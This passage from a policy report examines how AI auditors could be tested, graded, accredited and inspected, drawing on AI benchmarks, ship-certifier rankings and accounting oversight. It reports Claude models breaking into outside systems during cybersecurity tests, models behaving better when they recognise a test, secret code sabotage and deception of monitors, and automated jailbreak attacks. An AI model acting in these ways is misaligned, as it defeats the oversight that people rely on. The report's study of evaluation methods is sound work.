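Safety benchmarks also give conflicting results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. One widely used bias test produced rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. "Bias" covers several different problems, so the results may conflict without any of the benchmarks being wrong. Two competent evaluators could therefore test the same model for bias and reach opposite conclusions, and a regulator that scored both against one benchmark would penalise one of them for its choice of definition.

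Results also depend on how thoroughly the evaluator searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A scan of about 141,000 records found three incidents. Staff then came across records that the first search had missed, and found a fourth. Anthropic widened the scan to about 481 million records and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

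Those four incidents served as known cases for the wider scan, and it found all of them. That is reassuring, but a method that catches half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The scan's designers also knew beforehand what the four looked like.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own systems. In March, METR (2026) questioned how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. In May, METR (2026) found that a report on AI-automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

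In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) went further. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

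Anthropic reported that it had found little wrong, but METR could not tell how much the same methods would have found if more had been wrong. A test with planted faults would measure this recall, at least for the kinds of fault that someone knows how to plant. The review therefore supports testing checkers on known cases, though it also shows that the field is far from having a trusted test for the most dangerous faults.

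Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's November review of a different section of the report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but the greater access did not settle everything. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Nobody has measured METR's own recall as a checker. Readers can judge its reasoning but can't compare its conclusions with a known answer.

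In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, argues that it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' claims because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. Cotra says evaluators should instead investigate like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then see which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. This would work for faults that no tester can yet plant, but it depends on outsiders who have the time and skill to read the reports, and on companies that allow evaluators to publish the evidence.

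New auditing methods rarely come with a measured detection rate. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed an unusually complete procedure, with interview questions, a scoring guide and a report template. They tried it on two real systems and interviewed six experts to help assess whether it was usable and effective. The procedure found problems in both systems, but nobody knew how many there were to find, so the trial could not show how many it had missed. Kim and colleagues say the method needs further validation.

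### What a weak test can still do

A test too imprecise to rank two good auditors can still identify very bad ones. In the economic example, the thin audit finds 30 per cent of serious faults and the thorough one finds 90 per cent. With 20 planted faults and a pass mark of 12, the thin audit would pass about once in 200 attempts, and the thorough one would almost never fail. The test can therefore exclude the kind of audit that a mandate without standards encourages companies to buy. Even a crude test could have exposed the drug-testing laboratory that missed all the cocaine, if the samples had been disguised.

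The test can also work without a complete definition of a safe model. It can start with faults that nearly everyone agrees an auditor should report, such as a model that secretly sabotages code or a log that contradicts the published results. Disputed cases can be left for later. The results on AuditBench's hardest models suggest a problem, though. If all auditors score around 20 per cent, a pass mark can't distinguish careless auditors from careful ones who lack adequate methods.

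A low pass mark can also make some audits worse, because auditors who compete on price have a reason to spend just enough to pass. If the mark is 60 per cent, some auditors who would have found 90 per cent of the problems may cut their work until they find 65. This matters most where clients already want thorough audits and can recognise them. Where clients want only a certificate, auditors have the same reason to cut their work even without a test, and no pass mark limits how far they cut it.

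## Grading, accrediting and inspecting auditors

A pass/fail assessment gives auditors no reason to exceed the passing standard. Grades can give them one, because clients and insurers can prefer auditors with higher grades. Accreditation and inspection don't require scores. An accreditor examines an auditor's staff and procedures, and an inspector re-examines audits the auditor has finished.

### Grades for AI products

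MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, grades chatbots with a test called AILuminate. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explained in *AILuminate* that the testers send a chatbot prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, such as weapons, hate and privacy. According to MLCommons, the official test has 12,000 private prompts per language. A group of AI models judges the answers, and people check a small sample. The score is the percentage of answers that violate the test's rules.

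MLCommons turns the score into a grade by comparing it with a reference. It takes the two best-scoring models among those that are fairly small and openly available, and uses the worse of their two scores. The right-hand column below gives the resulting limits in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft version that also tests chatbots with tricks for getting past their safeguards:

| Grade | Rule | Violating answers, jailbreak version |
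|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers violate the rules | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference score | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference score | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score | 46.3% or more |

A chatbot that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in five can therefore be rated "Good", which few buyers would guess from the word. A moving reference has the advantage of tightening the limits as small open models improve, so better technology alone doesn't raise everyone's grade. There is little sign of grade inflation so far. Of the 39 systems in the jailbreak version, three were Very Good and none was Excellent on ordinary prompts, and none did better than Good under attack. MLCommons did not name the systems, so buyers can't use these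 grades.

The AI models that judge the answers are also checkers, and Ghosh and colleagues considered these models' mistakes the largest source of error they had observed. MLCommons tuned the models to let few harmful answers through, so they wrongly flag many harmless ones. The uncertainty in a system's score can span more than one grade, although the same bias affects the reference score and so partly cancels out. MLCommons keeps the official prompts and the judges' design secret, and it can permanently ban a system from the benchmark if the developer breaks its rules against gaming the test.

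A common test of this kind limits an auditor's freedom to be lenient, because the auditor doesn't choose the questions. But it consists of single prompts and answers, and a skilled attacker who adapted to the model would get many more harmful answers. In a preliminary study for the project, an automated method raised the success rate of attack prompts from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rounds of refinement.

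In February, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme that will condense such results into a risk label for non-specialists. Its backers include Google and Microsoft, which sell AI systems, and KPMG, which sells audits. Their support makes adoption more likely, but it also gives the graded companies an interest in where the grade limits are set.

An outsider can grade a company without being hired to do so. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it had worked with a diverse set of external testers. Such credit gives developers a reason to buy more checks than the law requires, but a company could earn it by hiring weak testers unless the reviewers also assess the testers' quality.

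### A public ranking of ship certifiers

Grading a checker requires someone else to examine what the checker has approved, and shipping has an unusually good system for this. Private certifiers survey ships and issue safety certificates on behalf of the countries where the ships are registered. The shipowner normally chooses and pays the certifier. Government inspectors in foreign ports can board a ship and detain it if they find serious defects. A group of mostly European maritime authorities pools the inspection results under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU).

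For each certifier, the authorities count the detentions for which inspectors held it responsible. They then compare the count with two limits, using the formula in Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026):

*Np* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(*Np*(1 − *p*)))

*N* is the number of inspections over three years, and *p* is the tolerated detention rate, which is 2 per cent for certifiers. A certifier above the upper limit has "low" performance, and one below the lower limit has "high" performance. The factor 1.645 allows for chance, so a certifier whose true rate is 2 per cent exceeds the upper limit about one time in 20.

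Paris MoU's *Recognized Organization Performance Table 2023-2025* (2026) ranks the Bulgarian Register of Shipping's performance as low because its 11 detentions in 273 inspections exceeded its upper limit of 9.8. DNV, a large Norwegian certifier, had 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections, far below its lower limit of 335. The Bulgarian Register's detention rate was about 28 times DNV's.

The authorities also rank certifiers by an "excess factor". They raise the tolerated rate one percentage point at a time until the certifier would no longer exceed the limit. A factor above 1 means low performance. At a tolerated rate of 3 per cent, the Bulgarian Register's limit would be about 13 detentions, so it needs less than one full step, and its excess factor is 1.35.

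The allowance for chance makes the ranking lenient towards small certifiers. One with three detentions in 60 inspections has a rate of 5 per cent, worse than the Bulgarian Register's 4 per cent, but still ranks as medium. Detentions also depend on the ships themselves, so a certifier whose clients run old, badly maintained ships will probably have more detentions than an equally strict rival.

The formula also tolerates a generous detention rate. The certifiers in the table together had 302 detentions in about 74,000 inspections, or 0.4 per cent, a fifth of the tolerated rate. Only two of the 31 named certifiers ranked as low. *Paris MoU's Information on new RO performance calculation* describes a stricter rule from July 2027, when a certifier will rank as low if its detention rate is at least twice the overall average. Applied to the 2023–2025 figures, that rule would put 18 of the 31 in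 the lowest group. The real number will differ, because the authorities will also change how they attribute detentions and will use separate criteria for certifiers with few inspections. But the comparison shows how much a certifier's grade depends on the threshold chosen.

### Whether badly ranked certifiers lose business

The ranking affects certifiers' business because port authorities use it to choose which ships to inspect. An owner who uses a low-ranked certifier can expect more inspections and delays, and so has a reason to switch to another.

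The evidence that shipowners leave low-ranked certifiers is mixed. In the 2018–2020 ranking from EMSA, the EU's maritime safety agency, three named certifiers ranked as low. Two of them, the Mediterranean Shipping Register and the Maritime Bureau of Shipping, are missing from the 2023–2025 table, which omits certifiers with fewer than 60 inspections. The third, the Veritas Register of Shipping, had almost as many inspections as before. Inspections for United Registration and Classification of Services rose from 89 to 379, although its detention rate was about 3 per cent in both periods. Inspections are an imperfect measure of business because inspectors board risky ships more often, but growth this large suggests that a mediocre ranking did not drive its clients away.

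A certifier can also rank badly for a long time and stay in business. The Bulgarian Register and the International Register of Shipping were already among the worst performers in the 2014 data, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Approves New Performance Lists*.

Owners may also respond to inspections by changing certifier. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, studied inspections of 7,500 vessels over six years and found that ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change certifier. An owner could be seeking a more lenient certifier, or a better-ranked one to avoid extra inspections. The ranking discourages the first kind of move and encourages the second only if it correctly identifies lenient certifiers.

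Frontier AI has too few audits for such a ranking. If the Illinois law produces a dozen audits a year and four firms share them equally, each firm will do nine in three years, compared with the Paris minimum of 60 inspections. A ranking would be more realistic for auditors of hiring software or for the EU's notified bodies, if authorities re-examined enough of the systems that these auditors and bodies had approved.

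### Grades for the depth of an audit

Brundage and colleagues propose to grade the audit itself. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how far an auditor looked and how much it had to take on trust:

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests through the model's ordinary interface, with some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and practice |
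| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, staff interviews and versions without safeguards | $1 million or more | Hidden projects and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and the right to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

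Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year with enough investment, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027. The cost figures are rough estimates.

The levels would help most with superficial audits, because customers and insurers could see from the stated level how much work an auditor had done. A legislature could also require a particular level, but Illinois did not.

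A level describes the auditor's access and effort, but it is little evidence of skill. A poor auditor could spend six months with a developer's internal records and still overlook a dangerous ability. The levels should therefore be paired with a measure of performance, such as proficiency tests.

Auditors could also inflate the levels. If auditors assign the level and the developer pays them, they have a reason to describe an AAL-1 audit as AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues would remove part of this incentive at AAL-3 by requiring someone other than the developer to fund the audit, but the lower levels have no such requirement.

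Public graders have similar trouble even when the business they grade does not hire them. Raji and colleagues cite a study of restaurant hygiene grades in ten jurisdictions, which found that grades were inflated and inconsistent and that grading took time inspectors could have spent on more serious hazards. They also cite a study in which food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent, which suggests that auditors should compare their judgements on the same cases before anyone publishes their grades.

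### Accrediting the certifiers

Accreditation is a check on the auditors themselves. A company that wants a certificate for how it manages AI hires a certification body, which examines the company against ISO/IEC 42001. This is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which a company controls its use of AI. A national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, assesses the certification body. Accreditors in different countries also review each other so that a certificate from one country can be accepted in another.

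ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for organisations that certify management systems, and covers areas such as the competence of audit teams and the time an audit needs. A minimum audit time would limit competition on price, but ISO/IEC 42006 is still a qualification standard rather than a performance standard.

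ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for the companies, also sets requirements for procedures and governance. MLCommons points out that it contains no measurements that would show whether a particular model performs within acceptable limits of risk. A certificate can therefore rest on procedures at every level. The accreditor confirms that the certifier's methods are sound, the certifier confirms that the company's are, and none of them has to test a model.

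Accreditors observe certifiers on a sample of real audits, but the auditors know they are being watched, so these visits have the same weakness as an announced proficiency test. The number of accredited bodies shows how much choice companies have rather than how good the auditors are, and more choice can make auditor shopping easier.

Accreditation has an uneven record. It did not prevent the certification failures behind the Grenfell Tower fire, where the accreditor trusted the certifier too readily. Raji and colleagues found accreditation in every American audit system they surveyed in which the audited company chose and paid a third-party auditor, so lawmakers evidently regard it as a necessary safeguard. Its effect on quality is harder to establish. Research on government licensing, the stricter alternative, is mixed. Several studies found that changing the licensing requirements for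 accountants had no meaningful effect on their quality, and one found that stricter licensing of dentists did not improve patients' outcomes.

Raji and colleagues still favour accreditation over licensing for AI auditors, partly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of services. Accreditors could make accreditation more demanding by linking it to outcomes. For instance, the American food regulator may withdraw an auditor's accreditation if a supplier the auditor certified is linked to an outbreak of illness. An AI accreditor could open an investigation whenever a certified system causes serious harm.

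### Reopening finished audits

The best-developed system for inspecting auditors comes from finance. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, turned out to have accepted misleading accounts. The board registers the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, writes standards for them and inspects their work. Each year it inspects the firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects most others at least once every three years.

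Inspectors choose some of a firm's completed audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. They check whether the auditor had gathered enough evidence for its opinion. This tests everyday work much better than a visit the auditor can prepare for, because the audit is already over.

The board's staff reported that 39 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2024 had serious gaps in the evidence, down from 46 per cent in 2023. The figure for the four largest firms was 20 per cent. Inspectors choose many of the riskier audits, so these rates don't describe audits in general. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the client's accounts were wrong. But a rate this high, more than 20 years after inspections began, shows that even an established profession with detailed standards often falls short of them.

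Two studies that Raji and colleagues cite suggest that inspection improves audits. In one, lower-quality auditors left the market after inspections began. The other found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not, which were mostly firms abroad. The second comparison is open to doubt because countries that keep foreign inspectors out may differ in other ways. Still, both findings are consistent with the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported more honestly when someone might repeat their measurements.

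When the board's inspectors criticise a firm's system of quality control, the board publishes the criticism only if the firm fails to correct the problem within 12 months. This gives the firm a strong reason to improve, but it also keeps clients and investors from learning which firms had problems and fixed them in time.

The board's political position is less secure than its long record suggests. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and transfer its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator that oversees it, but the provision failed in the Senate. The board was still operating in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues used it as their model for AI.

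### An overseer for AI auditors

Raji and colleagues proposed an audit oversight board for AI in 2022. The board could require companies to change auditors periodically, stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, and discipline those who break the rules. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) likewise argued for mandatory audits by professional auditors under government oversight.

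Brundage and colleagues give the fullest proposal for overseeing auditors. A non-profit body would write standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their accreditation. A government would approve the standards. Because the body would be private, it could pay more than government salaries, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. One method they suggest is to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

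A second audit would reveal more than the PCAOB's review of an auditor's working papers if the second auditor may use its own methods. The PCAOB's review can show whether the auditor ran the tests it described, but not whether better tests would have found more.

The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | What someone observes | Who pays | What a bad checker loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | A chatbot's answers | MLCommons and its supporters | Nothing, because the grade is for the product |
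| Paris ranking | Detentions of ships the certifier approved | Port authorities | Clients who want fewer inspections |
| Assurance levels | The time and access an audit involved | The developer, except at the higher levels | Nothing, unless someone verifies the level |
| Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 | Staff, procedures and some audits in progress | The certifier, from its clients' fees | Its accreditation |
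| PCAOB | Files of completed audits | Listed companies and brokers, through a levy | Reputation, fines or its registration |
| Proposed AI overseer | Completed audits, perhaps with repeat tests | Not settled; several sources | Fines or its accreditation |

### Objections to an overseer

Few developers buy frontier AI audits, and few auditors are qualified to do them. This makes audits easier to inspect, since with only a dozen a year, an overseer could examine all of them instead of a sample. But it also makes auditors harder to punish. If only three firms can test for biological risks, barring one might leave developers unable to comply with the law, so the overseer would hesitate to do it. The EU faces the same difficulty with its notified bodies.

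The shortage also makes independence rules harder to apply. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts own shares in AI companies. They add that other fields commonly bar auditors from earning more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees from one client, a limit that may be unworkable with so few AI developers. They suggest letting former company employees work as specialist subcontractors but not lead audits, and training academic researchers as auditors.

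Accreditation and inspection can keep new auditors out of the market. A small specialist firm may find more faults than a large accounting firm but have no compliance department to handle an inspector's requests. It may also refuse risky work if one lawsuit could cost far more than its fee. Inspection helps by removing weak auditors, but it may also drive out good small firms. Tiered accreditation, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, would reduce this problem by letting unaccredited specialists do limited parts of an audit under an accredited lead auditor.

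An overseer could also come under the influence of the people it supervises, since most of those who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or would like to. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a substantial share of the overseer's board to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, along with rules on conflicts of interest and several sources of funding. They would also let more than one government appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could control the overseer. Sharing these powers would protect it from a vote like the one in the House in 2025, but would make it slower to set up and harder for any one country's voters to hold to account.

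Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. An AAL-1 audit would cost a company at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold 0.06 to 0.12 per cent of its revenue. If a dozen developers bought such audits each year and the overseer repeated a fifth of the work, the repeats would cost roughly $0.7 million to $1.4 million a year, plus the cost of the overseer's staff. The burden could be serious for smaller companies. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that listed companies spend an average of $2.2 million meeting the financial reporting requirements of the law that created the PCAOB, a sum that would be prohibitive for many start-ups.

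Detailed standards can also make auditors worse at handling unusual cases. Raji and colleagues describe accounting research which found that strict rules brought auditors closer to what outsiders expected, but could also encourage box-ticking and discourage auditors from developing their own judgement. That risk is greater in AI, where the most important faults may be ones nobody had thought of when the standards were written. An overseer that mainly checked whether auditors had followed a list would reward box-ticking. Repeating some audits with different methods would let it also credit auditors for finding faults the list had left out.
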